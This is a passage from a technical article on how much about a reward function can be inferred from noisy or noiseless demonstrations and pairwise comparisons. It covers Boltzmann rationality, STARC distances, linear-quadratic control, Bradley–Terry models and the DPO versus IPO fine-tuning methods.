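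They prove that f has this property exactly when any two rewards more than ε apart lead to policies more than δ apart. To see why the condition is necessary, suppose f gives nearly the same policy for two distant rewards. A demonstrator could follow f but swap those two policies. Its behaviour would barely differ from f, yet an observer who assumes f would mistake each reward for the other.

Their Theorem 3 states that if the distance between policies behaves like ordinary distance, no continuous rule meets the condition under the STARC distance for any ε below 1 and any positive δ. A rule is continuous if small changes to the reward cause only small changes to the policy. Both noisy demonstrators are continuous at every positive temperature.

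The proof multiplies a reward R by a tiny number t and compares tR with −tR. These rank policies in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1. But both are almost zero, so under either one a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator acts almost uniformly at random, rather than making only rare mistakes. If two actions differ in value by 0.01α, where α is the temperature, the demonstrator takes the first action 50.25% of the time under one reward and 49.75% under the other.

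In an appendix, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this example is "not too concerning by itself", because such small rewards are unlikely. But they show that requiring all rewards to have some fixed size does not help. Adding the same large shaping term to tR and −tR makes their entries large but leaves the value gaps tiny, so the demonstrator remains almost indifferent. Excluding such pairs would require a lower limit on the size of what remains after removing shaping.

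Even with that limit, a small error in the noise model could still cause a large error in the reward inferred from nearly deterministic behaviour. In the two-state example, gaps of (10α, 30α) and (30α, 10α) are a STARC distance of 0.51 apart, but the mistake probabilities they produce differ by less than 0.00005 in each state. Doubling all four gaps brings the policies much closer together and leaves the STARC distance at 0.51. This low-temperature failure is therefore separate from the one in the proof, where nearly uniform behaviour can hide which action is best. At low temperature an observer can identify the best action but can't easily tell how much worse the others are.

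If the gaps have an upper limit as well as a lower one, the Boltzmann-rational rule becomes robust at any fixed temperature, provided δ is small enough. The shaping classes then form a closed and bounded set, so any two classes at least ε apart have policies that differ by at least some minimum amount. But this minimum shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls, and so does the error the observer can tolerate.

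### A guarantee that weakens at low temperature

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure error by the squared distance between reward parameters. They first show that for any record of continuous actions, they can construct a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed one but whose reward the observer infers very inaccurately. The construction changes the policy only at the recorded actions, and they consider it unlikely in practice.

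Their positive result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with curvature of at least c. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most 2/c times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the assumed one. In gridworlds and the game Lunar Lander, small divergences did not lead to large reward errors, either with simulated biases or with a bias derived from human demonstrations.

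The guarantee depends on c, which becomes very small at low temperature. For a Boltzmann choice between two actions, the curvature is p(1−p)/α², the Fisher information from the previous section. If gaps of up to 10α are possible, 2/c is about 44,000α². At a gap of 10α, the random lapses described above cause a divergence of 0.0023, for which the formula allows an error as large as the gap itself. Strictly, the theorem does not cover those lapses, because they violate the concavity assumption for gaps above about 3.4α.

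Larger errors in the noise model distort the inferred reward more. Chan and colleagues simulated several kinds of irrational demonstrator and compared an observer who knew the kind with one who always assumed Boltzmann noise at α = 0.1. The wrong assumption impaired the inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. For example, a short-sighted demonstrator may settle for a small nearby reward because it doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

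### Which errors leave the ranking intact

A wrong temperature only rescales the inferred reward, so it does not change the ranking of policies. The STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards is 0, however large the error in the temperature.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for both noisy models, assuming the wrong temperature is the only error that always preserves the ranking of all policies. The size of the error may depend on the reward function, but the demonstrator must have the same temperature in every state. Suppose its temperature is 0.05 in state 1 of the example and 0.5 in state 2, while the observer assumes 0.1 in both. The log-odds are 10 and 3, so the observer infers gaps of 1.0 and 0.3 instead of 0.5 and 1.5, and wrongly concludes that a mistake in state 1 is worse than one in state 2.

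Estimating the size of the reward requires accounting for the temperature. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) reports simulations of an observer estimating utilities from pairwise comparisons. When the observer fixed the noise scale at a wrong value, the error in the utilities was highly sensitive to that value. The errors shrank towards zero with more comparisons if the observer estimated the noise scale together with the utilities. Here too, the utilities need a fixed scale, for instance with the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1.

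The inferred reward still identifies the best actions under many more kinds of error. Skalse and Abate show that an observer who assumes Boltzmann noise infers a reward with the right optimal policies whenever the demonstrator gives every action some probability and gives the best actions the highest. This covers random lapses, normally distributed noise and temperatures that vary between states. An observer who assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator has no such guarantee if the model is wrong in any way.

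Errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities are more serious, because even a tiny one can lead to a reward with the wrong optimal policy. Suppose an observer of the two-state example assumes γ = 0.51 instead of 0.5. The reward formula allows any value function v, so the observer may choose one that is 0 in state 1 and 200 in state 2. The rewards are then −0.5 for staying in state 1, −102 for leaving it, 98 for staying in state 2 and 198.5 for leaving it. These fit the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly at γ = 0.51. At the true γ of 0.5, however, the best plan under these rewards is to stay in state 1 and leave state 2, the reverse of what the demonstrator does. The shaping term here is large, so a preference for small rewards would exclude this particular example.

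### Utilities without a noise formula

Charles Manski's 1975 maximum score method, from economics, avoids assuming a noise distribution. It treats the value of an option as a weighted sum of measured features, such as price and travel time, plus noise. It assumes only that the noise in the difference between two options' values has a median of zero. Under that assumption, a person picks the option with the higher weighted sum more than half the time, so the method chooses the weights that predict the most choices correctly.

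The relative sizes of the weights come from points of indifference. If a traveller chooses a train that is 20 minutes faster half the time when it costs $6 more, those 20 minutes are worth $6. This holds whether the noise is logistic, normal or includes random lapses. Choice frequencies of 99.9% and 99.9999% both count only as more than half, so the tail of the noise distribution no longer affects the inferred relative weights.

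*Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model* (2013) lists the method's strengths and weaknesses. The method allows the noise to vary between situations in an unknown way. But it determines the weights only up to a common scale, and it predicts only whether the probability of a choice is above or below one half. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of observations instead of the square root, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four.

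The options also have to vary enough to locate the points of indifference. If the features take only a few values, many different weights can predict the same choices. *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) identifies a further problem in this case, which is that the maximum score criterion places no restriction on the weights at an exact tie, even though a tie would give a precise equation for them. In the two-state example the choices do not vary at all, so the method would give only the signs of the two gaps, which is what an optimal demonstrator reveals.

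*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) applies the same idea to training language models on pairwise preferences. The noise curve is completely unknown but must be the same for all comparisons. Kallus proves that, with at least three possible responses and enough variation among them, the preferences determine the reward up to a positive scale and a separate shift for each prompt. That is enough to train the model, because a fixed limit on how far it may move from the original sets the scale.

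Three options help because differences in value add up. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. Logistic noise then implies that they prefer A to C 98.8% of the time, while normal noise implies 99.5%, so the third comparison helps show which curve is right. With enough such triples, the only way to rescale the differences and keep them additive is to multiply them all by the same number. Kallus's condition requires triples in which two of the options are almost equal in value. If every comparison is nearly deterministic, there are no such triples, and the observer cannot use this result to infer the shape of the tail.

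## What changes when actions are continuous

So far the demonstrator has chosen between separate actions. A driver choosing a speed, or a robot choosing how hard to push, picks from a continuous range, and some options are always almost as good as the best one. Lowering the temperature therefore makes mistakes smaller instead of rarer. An observer who can measure these small mistakes exactly has no extra difficulty inferring the reward at temperatures just above zero, but still loses information about it at zero.

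The simplest case is a single decision in which the action a can be any real number and the reward is

r(a) = −h(a − a*)²/2

Here a* is the best action and h > 0 is the curvature, which sets how quickly the reward falls on either side of a*. With no later steps, the Boltzmann-rational and MCE demonstrators are the same. Both choose a with a probability density proportional to exp(r(a)/α), which is a normal distribution with mean a* and variance α/h. An observer who knows this distribution and the temperature α can therefore recover a* as the mean and h as α divided by the variance.

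At α = 0 the demonstrator always chooses a*, whatever the curvature h, so its behaviour identifies the peak's location but not h. Identifiability therefore changes abruptly at zero, as it does with discrete actions. At every positive temperature only one pair (a*, h) fits the behaviour, while at zero a half-line of pairs with the same a* fits. If the reward need not be quadratic, any function with its maximum at a* fits at zero temperature.

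### Small mistakes instead of rare ones

The logarithm of the density changes with h at the rate 1/(2h) − (a − a*)²/(2α). Its average square, the Fisher information from one observation, is 1/(2h²). The temperature has cancelled, so the standard error after n exact observations is

h√(2/n)

Two hundred observations give the curvature h to within about 10%, whether α is 1 or 10⁻¹². For two separate actions with a gap of 20α, the same formula gives 120 million observations. The estimate of the best action becomes more precise as the temperature falls, because its standard error is √(α/(hn)). The estimate of h is finite as soon as two observed actions differ, because the estimated variance is then positive.

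With continuous actions, the value lost to the demonstrator's mistakes shrinks in proportion to the temperature α. The value gap of the chosen action is h(a − a*)²/2, which averages α/2 and exceeds α in 16% of choices at every temperature. Lowering α narrows the distribution of actions without changing its shape, so an observer who measures actions exactly can undo the narrowing by rescaling. With two separate actions, the gap stays at Δ as α shrinks, and the demonstrator has no intermediate action to choose.

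The exponential factor in the earlier sections therefore comes from the gap between actions, not from low temperature as such. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Hessian norm leads to the same conclusion. The curvature of their objective is α/(2h²) here, so their bound of order α/n implies a squared error in h of about 2h²/n. With two separate actions, the same calculation left a factor of exp(Δ/α) in the squared error.

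### Measurement noise and rounding

Real instruments are not exact. Suppose each recorded action includes an independent measurement error with variance ν². The recorded variance is then α/h + ν², and once α/h falls below ν², most of what the observer sees is the instrument. The table takes h = 1 and ν = 0.1:

| Temperature α | Recorded variance | h inferred if the observer ignores the noise | Observations for a 10% error if the observer knows ν |
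|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 240 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 800 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.09 | 24,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.01 | 2 million |

An observer who knows ν can subtract ν² from the recorded variance. The number of observations needed is then 200(1 + hν²/α)². At low temperatures this number is large and grows like 1/α², which is still much slower than exponential growth.

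Knowing ν only roughly is worse, because more data does not help. If the assumed ν² is off by up to 5% in either direction, the inferred curvature at α = 0.001 can be anywhere from 0.67 to 2. If the observer knows nothing about ν, the curvature isn't identifiable even at a positive temperature. Noise can only add variance, so the observer learns only that the curvature h is at least α divided by the recorded variance, and this lower bound goes to zero as α does. Noise in the demonstrator's own movements, such as a hand tremor, would have the same effect as measurement noise.

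When recorded actions are rounded, the probability of seeing a deviation from a* again falls exponentially in 1/α. Suppose the instrument records actions to the nearest 0.1, with a* in the middle of a step, h = 1 and α = 0.0001. The demonstrator's standard deviation is 0.01, so an action must be at least five standard deviations from a* to register as different, which happens about once in 1.7 million choices. The value gap at the edge of the step is 12.5α, and the observer must again wait for rare mistakes. If the demonstrator can choose only multiples of 0.1, the nearest alternatives to a* have a value gap of 50α.

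### The reward far from the best action

The observer learns about the reward only where the demonstrator acts. In a thousand choices, the largest mistake is typically about 3.4 standard deviations from a*, with a value gap of 5.7α. In a million choices, it is about 5 standard deviations away, with a gap of 12α. These gaps are slightly below α log n. With discrete actions, the observer can measure gaps up to that size but can only put lower bounds on larger ones.

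Beyond this range, the inferred reward depends on the assumption that the reward is quadratic. Suppose that actions lie between −3 and 3 and that the true reward is −(1 − exp(−a²/2)), which levels off as a moves away from zero. Its curvature at the peak is 1, the same as for −a²/2. At α = 0.01, nearly all actions fall within 0.3 of the peak, where the two rewards differ by at most 0.001. At a = 3, the true reward is −0.99 and the quadratic one is −4.5.

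An observer with unlimited exact data could still tell the rewards apart, since α log π(a) gives the whole reward up to a constant. With finite data, the difference first appears as a small fourth-power term near the peak. This term reaches two standard errors after about 100,000 observations at α = 0.01, and after about 10 million at α = 0.001.

A separate peak is harder to find. If the reward has a second peak as wide as the first but 1 lower, a demonstrator with α = 0.1 chooses an action near the second peak about once in 22,000 decisions. The two peaks behave like two discrete actions whose rewards differ by 10α.

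### Linear-quadratic control

Engineers have studied a sequential version of this problem since the 1960s. In linear-quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. The best action is then −Ks, where s is the state and the matrix K is the feedback gain.

In 1964, Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem of finding the quadratic costs that make a given linear feedback law optimal. For a system with one control, his test for whether such a cost exists uses the system's response to oscillations of different frequencies. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear feedback law has such a cost if the cost may include products of state and action, so observing a linear controller rules out very little.

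Take a system with one state variable and one control, where the next state is s + a plus noise and γ = 0.5. Let the reward be −0.75s² − 0.5a², so the demonstrator wants to keep the state near zero without acting too strongly. The optimal action is −0.5s, and the value gap of any other action a is (a + 0.5s)². This has the same form as the one-step problem with a* = −0.5s and h = 2, so the MCE demonstrator's actions are normal with mean −0.5s and variance α/2.

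Zhu, Gao and Li (2026) prove in *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* that the mean action does not depend on the temperature α, for any number of states and controls. The gain K is the same at every α, and only the covariance of the actions changes, in proportion to α.

If the observer assumes that the reward contains no product of state and action, a gain of 0.5 shows that the coefficient on s² is 1.5 times the one on a², but not how large either is. The reward −75s² − 50a² gives the same gain. In *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026), the user chooses the action cost freely and then looks for a state cost that reproduces the expert's gain. Here, an action cost of 50 would give a state cost of 75. The observer could determine the size of the coefficients from the action's variance, which the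 larger reward would reduce from α/2 to α/200.

If the reward may contain the product sa, one number remains free even at a positive temperature. Cao and colleagues derive every quadratic reward that fits a given normal policy, and the free number is the coefficient β in the value function βs². (Linear terms in the reward would add another.) All of these rewards produce a mean of −0.5s and a variance of α/2:

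| β | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25s² − sa − a² |
| −0.5 | −0.5s² − 0.5sa − 0.75a² |
| −1 | −0.75s² − 0.5a² (the true reward) |
| −1.5 | −s² + 0.5sa − 0.25a² |

The first row is −(a + 0.5s)², the reward of a short-sighted demonstrator who likes the action −0.5s. The other rows differ from it by potential shaping. Some values of β, such as −2, don't work because the demonstrator could earn unlimited reward by driving the state towards infinity. At zero temperature, the observer could also multiply the value gap (a + 0.5s)² by any positive number, so the compatible quadratic rewards have two free numbers instead of one.

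Cao and colleagues also work out when a reward that depends only on the state can explain the policy. In this system, it can do so only if the demonstrator's mean action is −s, which cancels the whole state in one step. The reward is then −cs² plus a constant, and the action variance, α/c, determines c. A mean action of −0.5s rules out such a reward, because only a penalty on acting would explain the smaller action.

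With several controls, the covariance supplies more than a scale. In the notation of Zhu, Gao and Li, it is

(α/2)(R + γBᵀPB)⁻¹

where R is the cost matrix for actions, B describes how actions move the state, and P is the matrix of the quadratic value function. The matrix in brackets, M, shows how costly errors in each control are, separately and in combination. Together, K and M give the value gap of every action in every state, (a + Ks)ᵀM(a + Ks).

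For a system with four state variables and two controls, a general quadratic reward has 21 coefficients, excluding linear and constant terms. The gain supplies eight numbers and the covariance three, and the remaining ten are the coefficients of the value function, which shaping leaves free. A deterministic controller supplies only the eight from the gain. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, prove the corresponding limit for a controller that replans at every step. With n state variables, m controls and no linear terms in the cost, its behaviour can identify at most mn cost parameters, after the observer has fixed the overall scale.

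Low temperature does not make the gain hard to estimate either. Suppose the one-variable system has no noise, so only the demonstrator's randomness moves the state. As α falls, the state varies less, but the actions also vary less around their mean, and the two effects cancel. Over a long run of n steps, the standard error of the gain is about √(0.75/n) at every positive temperature, or 0.06 after 200 steps. Noise in the environment improves the estimate because it moves the state without adding randomness to the choice of action.

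To imitate a linear quadratic regulator, a learner needs only the gain, which maps states to actions. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (Zhang and Ringh, 2023) shows that the cost is in general not identifiable, but constructs an estimator whose gain converges to the true one. Jin and colleagues show that all costs that reproduce the observed actions also produce the same action as each other in any state that is a weighted average of observed states, even if some weights are negative. In a system with one state variable, every state is such an average of any two different observed states, so these costs produce the same actions everywhere.

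### General spaces of states and actions

These examples rely on quadratic rewards, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the identifiability theorem to Borel spaces, a broad class that includes finite sets, intervals and ordinary multidimensional space. Their result covers MCE demonstrators with a fixed number of steps and rewards that may change from step to step. At any positive temperature, two rewards produce the same distribution over trajectories if and only if they differ only by potential shaping and changes on null sets, which are sets of state–action pairs that the demonstrator reaches with probability zero. The null sets are the same for every reward and every positive temperature, so the invariance partition is the same at every positive temperature.

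The theorem assumes bounded rewards and a finite reference measure, relative to which the entropy of a continuous choice is defined. A quadratic reward on the whole real line, with ordinary length as the measure, meets neither condition. Restricting the actions to a bounded interval satisfies both.

When actions are continuous, entropy depends on the variable used to describe the action, which is a modelling choice. The entropy of a driver's choice of speed can be measured over speed or over the logarithm of speed, and for the same behaviour the two options imply rewards that differ by α log(speed). This difference vanishes as the temperature α goes to zero.

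In a finite problem, an observer who knows a noisy policy and its temperature can work out the optimal actions. With continuous actions this can fail, because changing the reward on a null set can change which actions are optimal without changing the noisy policy. For example, if the reward is −a²/2 for actions between −3 and 3, except at a = 2, where it is 5, an optimal demonstrator always chooses 2. A noisy demonstrator chooses exactly 2 with probability zero, so the higher reward there does not affect its behaviour at any temperature α > 0, and its choices still concentrate at 0 as α falls. Requiring the reward to be continuous excludes such isolated points, so in this one-step problem the observer can again work out the optimal actions.

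## The same loss in comparisons between trajectories

Many systems learn a reward function from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A labeller compares two robot manoeuvres, or two answers from a language model, and picks the better one. The labeller is in effect a demonstrator who makes a single choice between two actions, so the earlier formulas for that case still hold, with the total reward of each option in place of an action's value.

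A trajectory fragment ζ is a finite sequence of states and actions, and its return G(ζ) is the discounted sum of the rewards along it. A labeller with temperature α prefers ζ₁ to ζ₂ with probability

P(ζ₁ over ζ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(ζ₁) − G(ζ₂))/α))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In its original form, every item has a positive strength, and an item with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three times out of four. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) converts each strength to a score by taking its logarithm, and only differences between scores matter.

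### Noisy comparisons reveal more than noisy demonstrations

Skalse and colleagues proved that, at any positive temperature, noisy comparisons between all possible fragments determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. The proof uses one kind of comparison, between a single transition and an empty fragment in which nothing happens. The empty fragment has a return of zero, so if the labeller prefers the transition with probability P, its reward is

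r(s,a,s′) = α log( P/(1−P) )

Potential shaping would change this reward and therefore P, so the shaping ambiguity that both noisy demonstrators leave is gone.

People may find it hard to compare an event with nothing at all. If they compare only complete trajectories from the starting states, their comparisons still cannot detect shaping by a function Φ that has the same value in every starting state. If trajectories in the two-state example can start in either state, the comparisons determine the reward up to one constant added to all four entries, whereas a noisy demonstrator leaves two numbers free.

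Skalse and colleagues stress that these results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair often enough to know P. In real data sets, however, the usual format is a prompt, two responses and a single label for the preferred one, often from a language model acting as judge (*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, 2026). One label does not show whether the choice was close, so the learner has to infer that by pooling similar pairs. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticises the standard training loss for treating all pairs alike, regardless of differences in quality.

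### Noiseless comparisons reveal an order

At α = 0 the labeller always picks the fragment with the higher return, so even unlimited data reveal only how the fragments are ordered by return. As with demonstrations, the invariance partition is the same at every positive temperature and becomes coarser at zero. Skalse and colleagues bound how much coarser it becomes. In every environment, the order determines how the possible transitions rank against one another and which of them have a reward of exactly zero, but not the scale of the reward. Whether it determines anything more depends on the environment.

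In the two-state example, it determines everything about the reward except its scale. Three of the four transitions tie with the empty fragment, so their rewards are zero, and the fourth ranks above it, so its reward is positive. The observer can therefore work out the ratio of the two value gaps, which they could not do from an optimal demonstrator's behaviour.

When outcomes are random, the order of complete trajectories does not even determine the best policy, because the observer has to weigh good outcomes against bad ones and the order does not show how much better one trajectory is than another. The order is enough when nothing is random, since each deterministic policy then produces a single trajectory from each starting state.

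Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 5, a risky one gives 11 or 0 with equal probability, and the episode then ends. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses these numbers to illustrate risk aversion. The risky action is better because its average reward is 5.5. A noiseless labeller ranks the outcomes 11, 5, 0. If the safe reward were 6, the outcomes would be ranked in the same order, but the safe action would be better.

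A labeller with α = 2 prefers 5 to 0 in 92.4% of comparisons and 11 to 5 in 95.3%. With a safe reward of 6, the two rates swap. The risky action is better exactly when the labeller prefers 11 to the safe reward more reliably than it prefers the safe reward to 0. At α = 0.2 the two rates still differ in principle, but with a safe reward of 5, the labeller picks the lower reward once in 72 billion comparisons of 5 with 0 and once in 11 trillion comparisons of 11 with 5.

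Longer trajectories can supply the missing weights. Take one state with three actions, whose rewards are 0, x and 1, and let γ = 0.5. Repeating the middle action forever returns 2x. Sequences of the other two actions can return any number between 0 and 2, so comparing them with the repeated middle action measures x. Ten well-chosen comparisons locate x to within a thousandth, even though the labeller never makes a mistake. In the same paper, Skalse and Abate show more generally that if two reward functions put trajectories in the same order, their returns differ only by rescaling and an added constant. This requires the order to cover every sequence of states and actions, and γ to be at least 0.5. The lottery has too few possible trajectories for this method.

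### Unanimous labels and infinite differences

When labellers nearly always agree, tiny changes in the preference rate produce large changes in the inferred difference:

| Preference rate | Inferred difference in return | Chance that 100 labels all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2α | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 4.6α | 37% |
| 0.999 | 6.9α | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 9.2α | 99% |
| 1 | infinite | 100% |

A hundred unanimous labels are compatible with any of the last four rows, and maximum likelihood estimation gives the infinite one, which is the separation problem again. With fewer labels, unanimity is common even when the preference is moderate. If 80% of people prefer one response, three labellers will all choose it about half the time. If each pair has only one label, every observed rate is 0 or 1.

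Training cannot reach an infinite difference, so the fitted difference depends on when training stops. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the observed label. On a pair whose labels all agree, each step of gradient descent increases the difference d (in units of α) by an amount proportional to 1/(1 + exp(d)). As a result, d grows like the logarithm of training time, and training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to it.

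Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that the best possible prediction under this loss is the log-odds of the preference, which they define as infinite when the preference is certain. Like Davidson and Marschak, they then exclude such preferences to analyse how well scores can fit the log-odds.

The paper is mainly about preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. Scores can reproduce preferences only if the log-odds add up across any three options. Wills and colleagues measure how far real preferences depart from this, and prove that a larger model cannot remove the resulting error. Strong preferences make such departures large. If people prefer A to B and B to C 99% of the time, the scores imply that they prefer A to C 99.99% of the time. If the real figure is 99.9%, the probabilities differ by less than a tenth of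 a percentage point, but the log-odds differ by 2.3.

### Deterministic preferences and fine-tuning

Developers use preference data to fine-tune language models, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original, or reference, model. The model maximises its expected reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. For two responses, the solution is

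odds of preferred response = reference odds × exp( reward difference / τ )

An infinite reward difference gives infinite odds for any τ. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) concluded in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more deterministic and has no effect when they are certain.

The problem is worst for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Azar and colleagues observe that separate reward models tend to underfit. Fitting unanimous pairs exactly would require infinite reward differences, but regularisation keeps them finite, which in turn keeps the language model close to its reference. On this account, using a separate reward model works partly because that model underfits, and the size of its reward differences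 depends on how it was trained as well as on the labels.

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the log-odds with the preference probability. IPO trains the model to maximise the probability that its response beats a randomly drawn alternative, minus the same kind of penalty. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the penalty always has some effect. The training loss pulls the model's log-odds between the two responses in each labelled pair towards 1/(2τ) above the reference model's, but not beyond it.

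The next table shows how often the fine-tuned model gives the preferred response when there are only two responses and the reference model gives each half the time. The penalties are on different scales, so τ is 10 for DPO and 1 for IPO, which makes the columns similar at a preference rate of 0.99.

| Preference rate | DPO, τ = 10 | IPO, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 55% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 61% | 62% |
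| 0.999 | 67% | 62% |
| 0.9999 | 72% | 62% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |

Azar and colleagues also trained both methods on three actions, with one comparison for each pair. One action won both of its comparisons. DPO ended up always choosing that action at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference when the penalty was strong. In another test, DPO gave zero probability to an action that never won. They consider this case much more common in real data, because a small data set samples many actions only once or twice. They used toy problems and left tests on language models to future work.

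IPO works without the lost reward differences rather than recovering them. Its column barely changes between a preference rate of 0.99 and certainty, although the difference in return rises from 4.6α to infinity. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives an explicit formula for the IPO policy, which also depends on the distribution of alternatives that responses are compared with. Suppose response A beats B 90% of the time and both always beat C. If the alternatives are only A and B, A's average win rate is 0.4 higher than B's. If 90% of them are C, the gap is 0.04, and IPO favours A over B one tenth as strongly on the log-odds scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between A and B would be the same in both cases.

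*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, a reply from December 2023, objected that IPO limits only the ratio between two responses' probabilities, not how far each moves from the reference. If a model can give three responses and the data compare only two of them, IPO fixes the ratio between those two, but the third can have any probability below 1. Azar and colleagues give the same example in an appendix, and their proof that the solution is unique assumes that the comparisons cover every response the reference model can give. The reply argues that real data almost never impose enough constraints, so IPO's regularisation can fail as well.

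### Responses that nobody compared directly

Strong preferences also make it hard to predict choices between options that nobody has compared, as in the earlier example from Xu and Kankanhalli. Suppose i beats k 99% of the time and j beats k 98% of the time. The predicted log-odds of i beating j are the difference between two large log-odds, and a small change in the rate at which i beats k changes the predicted probability that i beats j by more than 20 times as much.

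If the two rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a Bradley–Terry model would magnify such changes more than twofold in about 7% of cases and more than tenfold in about 0.3%. But both rates are extreme in these cases, as they are in data sets of strong preferences.

Xu and Kankanhalli tested this by using DPO to train the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons. They varied how often the second beat the third from 0 to 100%, in steps of five points, and never compared the first with the third. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raising the second animal's rate against the third from 0 to 5% should raise the first animal's rate against the third from 0 to 84%. The trained models' preferences did swing from nearly 0 to nearly 100% over comparatively small changes in the data. However,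 some of the swings occurred where the theory predicts little sensitivity, and Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that existing biases in the model and difficulties in training may explain them.

They describe a trade-off between representing strong preferences faithfully and making robust predictions. A developer who wants a general-purpose model might weaken the strong preferences, while one who only wants to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain might keep them. Asking people to rank three or more options also reduces the sensitivity, but these rankings cost more to collect.

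### Picking the best response

Unanimous labels do less harm when the learner needs only the direction of each preference. Wills and colleagues show that if a model's average loss is within ε of the lowest possible value, its accuracy in predicting which response people prefer is within √(2ε) of the best possible. This holds even when some preferences are certain.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) compares noiseless and Bradley–Terry labels. In its model, responses have independent, normally distributed rewards, and a policy uses M comparisons to select a high-reward response while staying within a divergence K of the reference policy. With either kind of label, the achievable gain in reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. The upper bound on the gain is the same for both, and the noise affects only the constant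 in the guaranteed gain.

Picking the best response requires only a ranking. Aouad and colleagues prove their guarantee by comparing every pair in a set of responses once. Noiseless labels then reveal the complete ranking, while with noisy labels each response is scored by the fraction of its comparisons it wins. Each response has one fixed reward, so choosing among them doesn't require comparing lotteries.

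They tested the law by training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of humans. The square-root law fitted well with both noiseless and noisy labels. The experiment measured the reward of the responses that the trained models selected, and a model can select good responses even if the reward differences it infers are the wrong size.

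## When the lost information matters and how to recover it

An observer who wants an optimal policy for the demonstrator's own environment needs to know only the best actions in each state. In the two-state example, every reward with two positive gaps makes it best to go from state 1 and stay in state 2. Under a general test from Skalse and colleagues, a data source is good enough for a task if any two rewards that fit the same data also lead to the same result for that task. Optimal behaviour passes this test here, as long as the observer rules out rewards under which unused actions tie with the best ones.

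They add that learning algorithms often fail to find an optimal policy, in which case the ranking of the other policies matters too. An agent that can't avoid every mistake should prefer the one in state 1, which loses 0.5 reward, to the one in state 2, which loses 1.5. A learned reward with gaps of (1.5, 0.5) has the right optimal policy but ranks the mistake in state 2 above the one in state 1.

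### Removing the best action

The sizes of the gaps also matter when the environment changes. Suppose an optimal demonstrator chooses among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. It always takes the first action, as it would if the rewards were 1, 0 and 0.8. If the first action becomes unavailable, the second is best under the true rewards and the third is best under the alternative, so an agent using the alternative gets 0 instead of 0.8.

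A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals which action is second best if the temperature is high enough. At α = 0.05, 10,000 choices include the action with reward 0.8 about 180 times, so the observer can estimate that its reward is 0.2 below the best action's, with a standard error of 0.004. The demonstrator takes the action with reward 0 only about once in 500 million choices. The observer almost certainly never sees it, concludes that its reward is at least 0.4 below the best action's, and can therefore rank it below the 0.8 action.

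At α = 0.01, even the 0.8 action has a probability of one in 500 million. The observer sees neither inferior action and learns only that both gaps are at least 0.08. The observer stops seeing the 0.8 action when α falls to about 0.022, where the crossover value α log n equals that action's gap of 0.2.

Chan and colleagues proved that a change of environment can make all of the missing information necessary. In their construction, arriving in state 1 gives a reward of θ, an unknown positive whole number. Arriving in state 2 gives 0 after action A and −1 after action B. In the original environment, A always leads to state 1 and B to state 2, so an optimal demonstrator always takes A, whatever θ is. In the new environments, A leads to state 2, and B leads to state 1 only some of the time. If B leads to state 1 with probability 2/7, for example, it is the better action exactly when θ is at least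 3. Other probabilities give other thresholds, so an agent that has to act well in all the new environments must know θ. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in the original environment reveals θ, because how often it takes each action depends on the difference between their rewards, which is θ + 1.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

Chan and colleagues' observer knows the form of the reward in advance. Without that knowledge, even the noisy demonstrator's behaviour would not be enough to identify the reward. A never leads to state 2 in the original environment, so behaviour there gives no information about the reward for that transition.

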